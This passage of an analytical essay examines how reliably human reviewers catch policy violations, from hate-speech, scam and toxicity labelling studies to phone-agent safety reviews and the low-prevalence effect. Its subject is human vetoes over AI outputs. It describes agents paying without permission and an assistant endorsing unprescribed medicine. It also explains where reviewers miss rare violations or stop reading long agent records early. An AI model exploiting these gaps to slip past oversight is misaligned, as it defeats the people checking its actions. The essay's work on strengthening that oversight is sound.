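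The evidence favours flags over finer judgements only slightly, and these studies don't settle how flags compare with rankings. The differences in consistency between kinds of violation are much larger.

### Hate, scams and adult content on Twitter

The best evidence on those differences comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues describe this work as the largest manual labelling effort in hate-speech research. They sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter, taking 45,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries.

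Three trained native speakers independently labelled every tweet, using a written guide based on Twitter's own policy. They marked a tweet as hate if it attacked a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, or promoted violence against one. They marked it as offensive if it was abusive but didn't attack such a group, which the hate policy allowed, and as neutral otherwise. For part of the sample, they also looked for scams and adult content. To check that reviewers were careful, the researchers hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and a reviewer who missed any of them had to redo the batch.

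Hate made up 0.29% of tweets on average across languages, and violent hate made up 0.025%. Agreement varied greatly with the kind of judgement.

| Judgement | Average kappa across languages | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content or not | 0.71 | 0.56 (English) | 0.92 (Turkish) |
| Violent or non-violent hate | 0.67 | 0.45 (Spanish) | 0.79 (Indonesian) |
| Hate, offensive or neutral | 0.47 | 0.36 (Spanish) | 0.65 (Turkish) |
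| Scam or not | 0.25 | 0.13 (Indonesian) | 0.39 (Arabic) |

Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both adult content and scams, the best and worst rows, so it hides the difference between them. The researchers' counts for 80,000 of the tweets show it. At least one reviewer flagged 2,037 as adult content, at least two flagged 1,268, and all three flagged 797. For scams, the numbers were 955, 148 and 34.

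These counts imply that two reviewers gave the same answer on about 99% of tweets for both adult content and scams, with agreement very slightly higher for scams. But when one reviewer flagged a tweet, a second reviewer agreed 70% of the time for adult content and only 19% of the time for scams.

The definition of a scam probably explains much of this. A scam is an attempt to deceive people for gain, and the reviewers saw only the text of a single tweet. An honest offer and a fraudulent one can use the same words, but reviewers can usually recognize sexually explicit text from the words alone.

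When the researchers rechecked their random sample five months later, 56% of the scam tweets had disappeared, compared with 50% of the adult content and 20% of the hateful tweets. Nearly all of the missing scams disappeared because Twitter had suspended the whole account, a decision that can draw on everything the account has done. A violation that reviewers cannot identify from one output may be easier to identify from a longer record of behaviour.

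#### How consistently did reviewers flag hate?

Neither kappa for hate in the table measures how consistently people flag it. Hate is so rare that the 0.47 mostly measures whether reviewers could tell offensive tweets from neutral ones. The 0.67 covers only tweets that already had a hate label, so it measures how well people sort violations after somebody has found them.

Of 423 hateful tweets, all three reviewers had originally flagged 103 as hate, and two of the three had flagged another 151. For the remaining 169, or 40% of these violations, only one reviewer had flagged hate and the other two had chosen a different label.

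Reviewers probably missed more violations than these figures show, because the study's first author rechecked only tweets that at least one reviewer had called hateful. Any violation that all three reviewers missed is not among the 423.

Agreement also varied between teams that applied the same policy in the same language. On the three-way judgement, kappa was 0.42 for the team that labelled English tweets in general and 0.64 for the team that labelled tweets from the United States. The teams had different members and read different tweets, so either difference could explain the gap. A kappa from one team of three is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

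#### Using software to choose what people review

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether software could find the hate by itself, using popular hate-speech classifiers, including Google's Perspective API, and the language model GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Neither GPT-5.1 nor any classifier setting caught most of the hate without also flagging a great many permitted tweets. The largest group of false flags were offensive tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted hate without endorsing it.

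The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If people reviewed only that slice, about 4.5% of what they saw would be hateful, nearly 16 times the base rate. At that rate, about 40% of the example reviewer's flags would be right, compared with about 4% on unsorted tweets. The 40% estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the permitted tweets in the slice are the ones that most resemble hate. Reviewers would also never see the other half of the hateful tweets.

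The researchers then simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by suspicion and early engagement (likes, replies and shares), and people review the highest-ranked tweets first. Three people review each tweet, and each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour. With Twitter's reported staffing, the system would prevent about 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement would cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue for all eight languages, or 1.3% for English alone. Sending 80% of all hateful tweets to reviewers would cost about twice as much, 16.6% of revenue.

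The first target takes less work to meet because engagement is so concentrated. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, and about 11% of them received 80% of the total. Prioritizing posts by engagement suits a platform that wants to limit how many people see hateful posts, but is less useful to an AI operator if an output that nobody else sees can still do serious damage, such as a command that deletes a database.

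Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate on the platform reflects how companies allocate resources rather than a technical limit. However, their simulation counts a hateful tweet as caught as soon as it reaches the reviewers. In their own data, a simple majority vote would have missed 169 of the 423 hateful tweets. With more staff, reviewers would see more violations, but the simulation does not estimate how many of those they would flag.

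### Other kinds of violation

The Punjabi song data also suggest that people agree most when the words themselves show the violation. Kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.75 for drug references, 0.67 for misogyny, 0.64 for violence and 0.50 for gang references. A listener can recognise a swear word without context, but may need to know local slang, or who belongs to which group, to recognise a gang reference. With only 158 segments, small differences such as the one between misogyny and violence could easily be due to chance.

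For casteism, meaning abuse or discrimination based on caste, kappa was −0.0016, but Kaur and colleagues note that the shared segments contained very few examples. The formula gives this value if one of the four reviewers flagged one segment and nobody flagged anything else, in which case raw agreement would be 99.7%. Neither figure shows how well these reviewers would recognise casteism in a set with many casteist lyrics. For religious abuse, kappa could not be calculated because all the labels were the same.

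A safety report that lists agreement for dozens of rules can easily contain numbers like this. The rules against the most serious harms may well have the fewest examples, which would make their kappas the least informative.

For AI systems that take actions, the early evidence is fairly encouraging. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone, stopping each one when its next action could break a rule. For example, a user asks the agent to download a song, but a page demands a paid subscription first. The agent should ask before it pays. Two people who worked with mobile apps independently labelled a sample of the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. They could see the user's instruction, the earlier steps, the screen and the rules on what the agent could do without asking.

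The two reviewers agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions, with a kappa of 0.78. That is higher than most figures for hate speech, perhaps because "did the agent pay without permission?" has a more definite answer than "is this tweet an attack on a group?". The reviewers also had the context they needed, unlike the people looking for scams.

The third label is useful to anyone designing a veto, because an agent that taps a blank part of the subscription page has done no harm but hasn't shown that it would respect the rule. AutoGLM 9B, one of the eight agents, acted unsafely in only 9.5% of cases but did nothing useful in 71.5%. A reviewer who could only flag or pass would have passed those failures along with the safe actions. The low flag rate would look like good behaviour, but it might not last once the agent became more capable.

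Tang and colleagues also gave the two reviewers 40 borderline actions. The reviewers agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.75, almost the same as on the representative actions. With so few cases, the kappa is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.91). Still, the cases that researchers expect to be difficult may not be the ones that divide reviewers.

### The circularity of "clear" violations

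Supporters of human vetoes may reply that they claim only that people reliably flag clear violations, not that reviewers agree about subtle insults or possible scams. The value of that claim depends on what "clear" means.

If a clear violation is defined as one that all the reviewers flag, then they agree perfectly on clear violations by definition. In the Twitter data, 34 of the 955 tweets that at least one reviewer had flagged would count as clear scams under this definition. An operator cannot conclude from the reviewers' agreement on those 34 that they are reliable on scams.

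Even random flagging can produce clear violations in this sense. If three reviewers each flag 10% of 100,000 outputs at random, all three will flag about 100 of the same ones. Chance doesn't explain the 34 scams, because these reviewers flagged so few tweets that, flagging at random, they would almost never have all picked the same one. Some scams evidently do stand out. But the operator needs to know what share of all scams stand out, and can't calculate that from unanimous flags.

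Choosing the test cases by agreement is a milder version of the same mistake. Tonneau and colleagues expect reviewers to make especially few errors on extreme hate, partly because agreement in their data was highest there. This is plausible, but the people who judged whether hate was violent saw only tweets already labelled as hate, so the test left out any violent tweet that the first reviewers had failed to recognise as hate.

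To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to decide which violations are clear before the reviewers label anything, using something other than the reviewers' opinions. A fixed list of phrases is a poor guide. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing members of a group, chosen to find only unambiguous violent hate. The researchers read the 90 tweets the search returned and found that only five were genuine violent hate. People can also repeat a violent slogan to report or condemn it.

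A better test would define a clear violation by facts the testers control. For the phone agent, it could be any payment the user had not authorised, where the screen showed the price and the record contained no permission. The testers could create such cases, mix them with permitted payments and count how many of the violations reviewers flag. The result would be informative whether reviewers missed 2% of the violations or 30%.

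The testers could also build pairs that differ in a single fact, as He and colleagues do to test AI models. In one of their examples, a user asks about lifting a load with a visibly frayed sling, or about using the same sling in a lesson where it carries nothing. Only the first request needs a warning. If human reviewers gave both requests the same label, they would have missed the fact that matters, however well they agreed with each other.

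Some violations are a matter of judgement, with no simple factual test. For these, one group of experts could grade each case as clear or borderline, with plenty of time and full context, and a separate group could then flag the cases under normal working conditions. This is weaker than planting known violations, because both groups may share a blind spot, but the second group can still fail the test. Reviewers could also record how sure they are before seeing anyone else's answer, as the Punjabi and phone-agent reviewers did when they marked uncertain cases. An operator could then check whether confident flags are more often right.

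The results of all these tests need to include the share of realistic violations that are clear. A reviewer who catches 99% of clear violations and 40% of the rest catches about 93% overall if nine in ten violations are clear, but only 46% if one in ten is. If a system learned to avoid clear violations, that share would fall, and reviewers would catch a smaller percentage overall even if they were as good as before.

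### What platforms' error figures can reveal

The accuracy rule in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only automated moderation, so it doesn't require platforms to publish how often their human reviewers are wrong. Large platforms check far more content than any researcher, so their records should be the best source on human error.

When a platform restores a post after the user appeals its removal, the original flag was probably false. The number of successful appeals understates the number of false flags, because many people never appeal. The success rate may overstate how often flags are false, since people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

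Appeals against removals don't show how many violations a reviewer misses. The example reviewer wrongly blocks 4,985 permitted posts and misses 90 violations. If users appeal a tenth of those blocks and win every time, the platform records about 500 reversals. It would record the same number if the reviewer had missed 900 violations, because a missed violation stays up and leaves no removal to appeal. Complaints from users who reported a post can expose some misses, but not violations that nobody reported.

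Removal counts are no better evidence of consistent flagging. According to Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter's transparency report for the second half of 2021 presented hate speech as one of the categories Twitter acted on most. Yet about 80% of the hateful tweets in their 2022 sample were still online five months later. A platform can remove many violations and still leave up many more. The 80% figure doesn't measure human error either, because reviewers may never have seen most of those tweets.

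To estimate misses, a platform needs to know how many violations there were to begin with. Wei and colleagues point out that it can work this out from prevalence, another name for the base rate, which people estimate by labelling a random sample. Then

share of violations caught = violations removed / (total posts × prevalence)

If 2,000 of a platform's million posts (0.2%) are violations and it correctly removes 1,200 of those, it has caught 60% of violations. The sample used to estimate the violation rate has to represent posts as they were before any removals. Facebook's published prevalence figure comes from content that people have seen, so it leaves out anything the company removed before anyone saw it. Using that figure unadjusted in the formula could make moderation look better than it is.

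The formula measures how much the whole system catches, not how good its reviewers are. To separate the two, the platform would also have to record which missed violations a person had looked at and approved. Even then, the score depends on the people who decide which posts in the sample are violations. If they overlook the same kinds of violations as the regular reviewers, those violations are missing from both the top and the bottom of the fraction and don't lower the platform's score.

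## Disagreement about what the policy forbids

If the policy settles a case, and one reviewer flags the output while another passes it, one of them is wrong. But the policy often doesn't settle the case, and even when it does, reviewers may not accept the rule. An operator who sees only the conflicting decisions cannot tell whether to retrain the reviewers, rewrite the policy or reconsider what it forbids.

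### Slips, unclear rules and differing values

Suppose a user with a migraine asks an AI health assistant about a partner's prescription tablets. The assistant replies that plenty of people borrow one and that a single dose is usually fine for a healthy adult. The policy forbids advising anyone to take prescription medicine that no doctor has prescribed for them.

One reviewer skims the exchange, takes the tablets for ordinary painkillers and mistakenly passes the answer. The next day, the reviewer rereads the exchange, notices the word "prescription" and flags the answer.

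A second reviewer notices the word at once but isn't sure whether the assistant gave advice, since it only described what other people do and how risky it is. The policy doesn't define advice, so careful reviewers can disagree about whether this response counts. The company can fix this by adding to the policy that making an unprescribed medicine sound acceptable counts as advising.

A third reviewer understands the new wording and still passes the answer, because they believe adults in pain are entitled to hear how small the risk is. Explaining the rule again won't change this reviewer's decision. The company can require reviewers to apply the rule even if they disagree with it, which may make their flags consistent, but their values will still differ.

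In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same three causes because they call for different responses. Slips call for training and quality control, unclear rules need to be rewritten, and differing values call for deliberation about whose views to follow. They add that unclear rules and differing values often overlap. For example, to decide whether the remark about other people counts as advice, the company has to decide how much it cares about the user's freedom to choose.

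A rule can sound precise and still divide the people who apply it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the term "consequential ambiguity" for how much people disagree when deciding whether specific actions comply with a statement. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 posts from each of three collections of toxic text. They first treated certain words as offensive wherever they appeared, then allowed for context, then asked whether the post would be acceptable from a member of the group it mentioned. The majority label for a post could change depending on which of these three readings they used. At most five people labelled each post, and all of them had co-written the paper, so this is only an illustration.

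Slips can also be hard to identify. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) separate disagreement that shrinks when reviewers get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that persists regardless. They also point out that beliefs change, so someone who gives a different answer a year later may have changed their mind rather than slipped.

### Removing the slips

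Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, devised a way to estimate how much reviewers would still disagree if no one answered by mistake. They define a reviewer's "primary label" as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Their main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic, and about 100,000 of the judgements came from people judging a comment they had already judged.

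The method first estimates p, the chance that a single answer differs from the reviewer's primary label. A reviewer who gives two different answers to the same comment must have departed from their primary label exactly once. If r is the share of repeated judgements that conflict, and slips are independent, then

r = 2p(1 − p)

p = ½ × [1 − √(1 − 2r)]

Few people judged the same comment often enough to estimate p for each person and comment, so the researchers sorted comments into 20 bands by the share of "toxic" answers and estimated p for each band. In the band where 55% to 60% of the answers were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18.

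Next, the method recovers the primary labels. If s is the share of reviewers whose primary label is "toxic", the share q who actually answer "toxic" is

q = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p

and therefore

s = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that six of ten reviewers called toxic, s is about 0.65. Removing the slips changes the split from 60–40 to 65–35, so most of the disagreement on this comment is stable. If fewer reviewers dissent than the number of slips expected, the method treats the reviewers as unanimous.

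Finally, the researchers draw about ten primary labels per comment from these estimates and score a classifier against each one. If the classifier calls this comment toxic, it is right for about 65% of reviewers.

#### A perfect score that falls to 0.73

The usual metric for toxicity classifiers is ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

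The best published model on the Jigsaw data scored 0.95 against the majority label for each comment. Gordon and colleagues considered a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label, which would score 1 on that measure. It scored only 0.73 against the individual primary labels. A real model that they trained scored 0.97 against the majority labels and also 0.73 against the primary labels, so a better model would have scored almost no higher against the primary labels.

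For a classifier that answers only yes or no, ROC AUC is the average of the share of "toxic" labels it matches and the share of "not toxic" labels it matches. The imaginary classifier scored 0.73 and matched 49% of the individual "toxic" labels, so it must have matched about 97% of the "not toxic" ones. About half of people's settled judgements that a comment was toxic therefore came from reviewers whom the majority outvoted. A classifier that predicted how divided people would be could score above 0.73, because ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, but a platform still has to either remove each comment or leave it up.

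The next table shows how the hypothetical classifier performs on five tasks, first against all the original labels and then with the estimated slips removed.

| Task | Measure | All labels | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
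| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Nearly everyone agrees with the majority answer on the two classic tasks at the bottom, but many people disagree with it on toxic comments and adult content. Removing accidental labeling errors barely reduces that disagreement, so telling reviewers to be more careful would address only a minor cause of the conflicting flags.

The improvement for credibility is larger but less certain. Nobody had judged those articles twice, so the researchers predicted each person's answers from patterns among similar people and counted an answer as a slip when it didn't match the prediction. This method can count a firm but unusual opinion as a slip. On the Jigsaw comments, it gave 0.81 instead of 0.73. The researchers also used it for the two classic tasks.

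Gordon and colleagues tested the main method on 577 comments that some people had each judged at least three times, taking each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The adjusted scores were closer to the true scores than those based on single answers were, by 27% for accuracy and 36% for ROC AUC.

Experience doesn't remove the disagreement either. Gordon and colleagues cite research on a popular Reddit forum, where kappa was 0.46 for comments judged by two of the forum's expert moderators. The moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

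The method cannot separate unclear rules from differing values, because people answer consistently in both cases. Under a common definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. Two people who consistently disagree about a comment may have read "disrespectful" differently, or they may agree on the word's meaning but have different standards of respect.

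### Who the reviewer is

If values cause some of the stable disagreement, people with different backgrounds might flag different outputs. The best-known test of this for chatbots is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had people try to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, then recruited 123 Americans to each judge all 350 of the resulting conversations. After they excluded 19 reviewers for careless work, every conversation had 104 judgements instead of the usual three to five.

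*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among annotators in DICES, with an alpha of 0.24, and finds that their age, gender and ethnicity only weakly predict their answers. Agreement was similar in a larger collection of toxicity labels, but demographic differences were stronger, especially between age groups.

Much of the disagreement may come from the question reviewers were asked. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the wording used for a companion set of 990 conversations, which asked whether reviewers perceived the chatbot's last reply to be unsafe for any reason, including bias, misinformation and bad advice. In the example given, the chatbot tells someone that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Reviewers had no rule to apply, so they had to decide for themselves what "unsafe" meant.

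Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this work to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and had 20 to 30 of them rate the harmfulness of each of 1,000 images together with the request that produced it. Agreement was again 0.24, but the researchers had chosen images because they divided earlier reviewers. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that DICES did not select for disagreement, so the matching figures don't show that images and conversations are equally contentious.

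The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher rating than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference, and the probability that a Black reviewer gave a higher rating than a White one was 0.57. But small differences can change a verdict. The researchers simulated panels of five people and found that panels of Black, Latino or South Asian reviewers would each flag 24 to 28 images for bias that panels of everyone else would pass, or 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category.

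Rastogi and colleagues also compared their reviewers with five people trained in safety guidelines, who had judged the same images earlier. The trained reviewers passed many images that the diverse group rated as harmful, particularly for bias. The trained reviewers may share a blind spot, but the researchers exaggerated the gap by prioritizing images that the submitter had called unsafe and most of the trained reviewers had passed. The two groups also answered different questions, and nobody recorded the trained reviewers' backgrounds, so the effects of training and background cannot be separated. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half also give no information about who the reviewers were.

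The differences between groups narrowed when reviewers judged how harmful other people would find an image instead of how harmful they found it themselves. For instance, the probability for women and men fell from 0.55 to 0.52. *Just a strange pic* (2025) likewise reports more overall agreement about harm to others than about harm to oneself. People can evidently set aside some of their own reaction when asked to.

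Demographic groups are also a crude proxy for values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a person's moral values and past labelling behaviour predicted their safety judgements better than demographics did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists failed to agree reliably on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes the disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms, so better-qualified reviewers would not necessarily produce more consistent flags.

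People disagree much less about some harms than others. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in eight countries where opinions about sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight regarded support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful. This suggests that human vetoes are more reliable for extreme harms, although people who agree that something is terrible may still fail to recognise it in a particular output.

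### Inferring a reviewer's own rule

Asking reviewers to explain their flags takes time, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each reviewer's rule from the flags themselves. An AI model marks which features from a long list appear in each conversation, such as a false factual claim or a chatbot changing the subject. A program then looks for combinations of features that predict the reviewer's flags, such as "A and B, or C and D". Comparing these combinations with ones fitted to expert labels shows where the reviewer and the experts differ.

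The method revealed several patterns in DICES. Some reviewers flagged conversations in which the user said something harmful but the chatbot responded safely, although their instructions were to judge only the chatbot. Others flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, and others flagged friendly follow-up questions from the chatbot about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled the examples of all three patterns safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections to changing the subject have merit, because the instructions didn't specify whether doing so was good enough.

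Reviewers' judgments also differed by age and education. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial reviewers tended to call this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, college-educated reviewers flagged a suggestion to drink tea for a cough, apparently as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less accepted it.

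The evidence that the method works comes mostly from AI models acting as reviewers. When the researchers told the same model to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, the inferred rules showed the difference. On ordinary labels from five models, the combinations of features predicted 71% to 83% of answers correctly. The operator also cannot tell from an inferred rule why a reviewer follows it. A reviewer who flags conversations with abusive users may have misunderstood the task, or may believe that a chatbot should never answer abuse mildly. The operator can use the pattern to decide what to ask that reviewer about.

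### Applying a rule instead of an opinion

Many of these results come from asking people what they think, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive labelling and recommend for finding out what people believe. A veto requires prescriptive labelling, in which reviewers apply one written standard whether or not they agree with it. If reviewers then disagree with each other, either someone has misapplied the standard or the standard is inadequate, and the operator can correct either problem.

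To test this, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given detailed guidelines agreed much more often. The agreement figures imply that all three groups flagged between 17% and 21% of the posts, so the base rate doesn't explain the difference. People given only a short definition disagreed about much the same posts as those giving their own opinion, which suggests that they relied on their own opinions too.

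This explains an earlier result that seems to be evidence against written rules. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about refugees. Of these people, 25 also saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Even the researchers, who knew several definitions well, reached only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

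People who saw Twitter's definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Each person who saw it also nearly always gave the same answer on whether a tweet was hateful and whether to ban it. They adopted the rule as their own view but still disagreed about which tweets it covered. The definition was only two sentences long, and an AI company that gives reviewers a similarly short rule should expect the same result.

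#### Tests on real moderation decisions

Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that detailed guidelines can increase agreement on 200 tweets, but not that the resulting flags were right or that the guidelines would work as well on everything a platform receives. The Twitter study by Tonneau and colleagues, including Röttger, also gave reviewers a detailed, prescriptive codebook. Kappa for sorting tweets into hate, offensive and neutral was 0.50 across the whole set, and the researchers note that people agree only moderately at the boundary between hate and other speech. The codebook did not prevent these conflicts, though some were probably slips, since the reviewers worked through very large batches.

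*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) compares rules and opinions most directly. The researchers collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Ten Arab reviewers judged each post twice, first by Facebook's community standards and then by their own opinion. Agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied the standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion.

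The reviewers could follow a rule they disliked. They found a violation in 41% of judgements but wanted the post removed in only 29%, so in at least 12% of judgements they found a violation but would have left the post up. They also labelled 94% of 50 deliberately clear test posts correctly, although this figure excludes reviewers who scored below 80%.

In 59% of judgements, the reviewers found no violation in posts that Facebook had apparently deleted for breaking the same standards. Only 44 posts were judged violations by all ten reviewers. The sample probably overstates the conflict, because people who feel wronged are more likely to submit a post. Facebook may also have made many mistakes. But the rules also contribute to the disagreement. One of them forbids praise for groups engaged in terrorist activity, and the definition that the reviewers saw named no groups. About 41% of the posts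 concerned Palestinian resistance groups and their leaders. Reviewers applying the rule to those posts have to decide for themselves which groups are terrorist, so their political disagreements carry over into their judgements about violations.

Facebook could remove that uncertainty by giving reviewers a list of groups. The flags would then be more consistent, but people who objected to the list would still think many of the flags were wrong. Prescriptive labelling moves an argument about values from the reviewers to whoever writes the policy. Röttger and colleagues consider it an advantage that the chosen belief is then visible and open to challenge. They also accept that no guidelines cover every case, so reviewers must sometimes use their own judgement.

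Gordon is more doubtful, warning in Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) that more precise definitions may only lead people to suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This objection is serious if the aim is to learn what the public finds toxic. He and others later developed jury learning, which lets an operator choose whose opinions a classifier reflects. A reviewer deciding on a veto, however, is supposed to set personal views aside. The danger is that the operator will mistake consistent flags for proof that the policy forbids the right things.

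An operator can investigate why reviewers disagree about its own outputs by asking them for more than a flag. Giving reviewers some of the same outputs again a few weeks later would reveal many of the slips. Reviewers could also record which guideline they applied to each output, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes, and conflicts that cluster around one guideline would suggest a problem with its wording. Asking separately whether the output should be allowed, as Magdy and colleagues did, would show where reviewers understand the policy but disagree with it. With the migraine answer, the first reviewer would change their flag, the second would point to the word "advising", and the third would agree that the answer broke the rule but say that the company should permit it.

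## Missed violations when violations are rare

A reviewer who understands the policy and agrees with all of it can still miss many violations because they are rare. A test in which half of the items are violations hides this problem, because the reviewer expects violations. At a base rate of 0.3%, a reviewer sees more than 300 permitted outputs, on average, between violations.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 in people searching simulated baggage. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

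Professionals, including airport screeners, show the effect too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate of breast cancer among women screened in North America at three or four per thousand, close to the base rate in the standard example. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the later session.

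How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer applying a policy with several dozen rules is in a similar position, because most of those rules will hardly ever come up.

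Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. How far it applies to text depends on why people miss rare targets.

### Why a good reviewer becomes too cautious

People who see few targets mostly raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before saying yes. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low base rates (1% to 30%) with medium ones (40% to 60%), from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "no" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Discrimination, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

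The example reviewer might catch 86% of violations on a balanced test, with a neutral criterion, but only 70% at work. If months of seeing almost nothing but permitted outputs make the reviewer even more reluctant to flag, the catch rate might fall to 50% and the false-flag rate from 5% to 1.5%, while d′ stays at 2.17.

On 100,000 outputs with 300 violations, this last change raises misses from 90 to 150. It also cuts false flags from 4,985 to about 1,500, so precision rises from 4% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 98%. A manager who watched only precision, accuracy and complaints about wrongly blocked answers would think the reviewer had improved.

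By one standard, the reviewer has. If b is the base rate and a miss is k times as bad as a false flag, the criterion that does the least total harm is

c = ln[(1 − b) / (k × b)] / d′

If both errors are equally bad (k = 1), the best criterion for the example reviewer is about 2.7, which would catch about 17 of the 300 violations and wrongly flag about eight outputs. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* notes that becoming cautious about reporting rare things is probably adaptive in most of life. It is a bad habit when misses are much worse than false flags. Catching 70% of violations is the right balance if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false flag, and catching 50% is right if it is about 30 times as bad. If the operator never tells reviewers which balance it wants, they have to choose a criterion from experience, and in their experience almost no outputs are violations.

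The direction of the shift is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons, because the rest lacked the necessary data. Few of the studies tested base rates below 1%, though many policy violations are probably that rare.

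### Stopping too soon

People may also stop looking earlier when they expect to find nothing. In an experiment in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people searched noisy images for a faint letter T. They took 13.5 seconds on average to decide that there was none when 4% of the images contained one, and 22.8 seconds when 44% did. Early stopping doesn't always occur, though, as the two times were almost the same when people searched for blurry discs that imitated tumours.

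For AI oversight, this matters most with long outputs. A reviewer who stops two-thirds of the way through an agent's record hasn't seen the last third, so asking that reviewer to flag more readily won't reveal a deletion near the end. Setting a minimum review time may not help either, since Chen and Howe cite work in which longer compulsory search times did not reduce misses in difficult searches.

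Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people miss rare targets out of haste, often pressing "no" too quickly, and will correct themselves if allowed. Peltier and Becker (2017) note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that other researchers could not replicate this and that Mitroff himself later reported the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation, inattention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets at base rates of 10% or 50%.

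### When rarity makes people flag more

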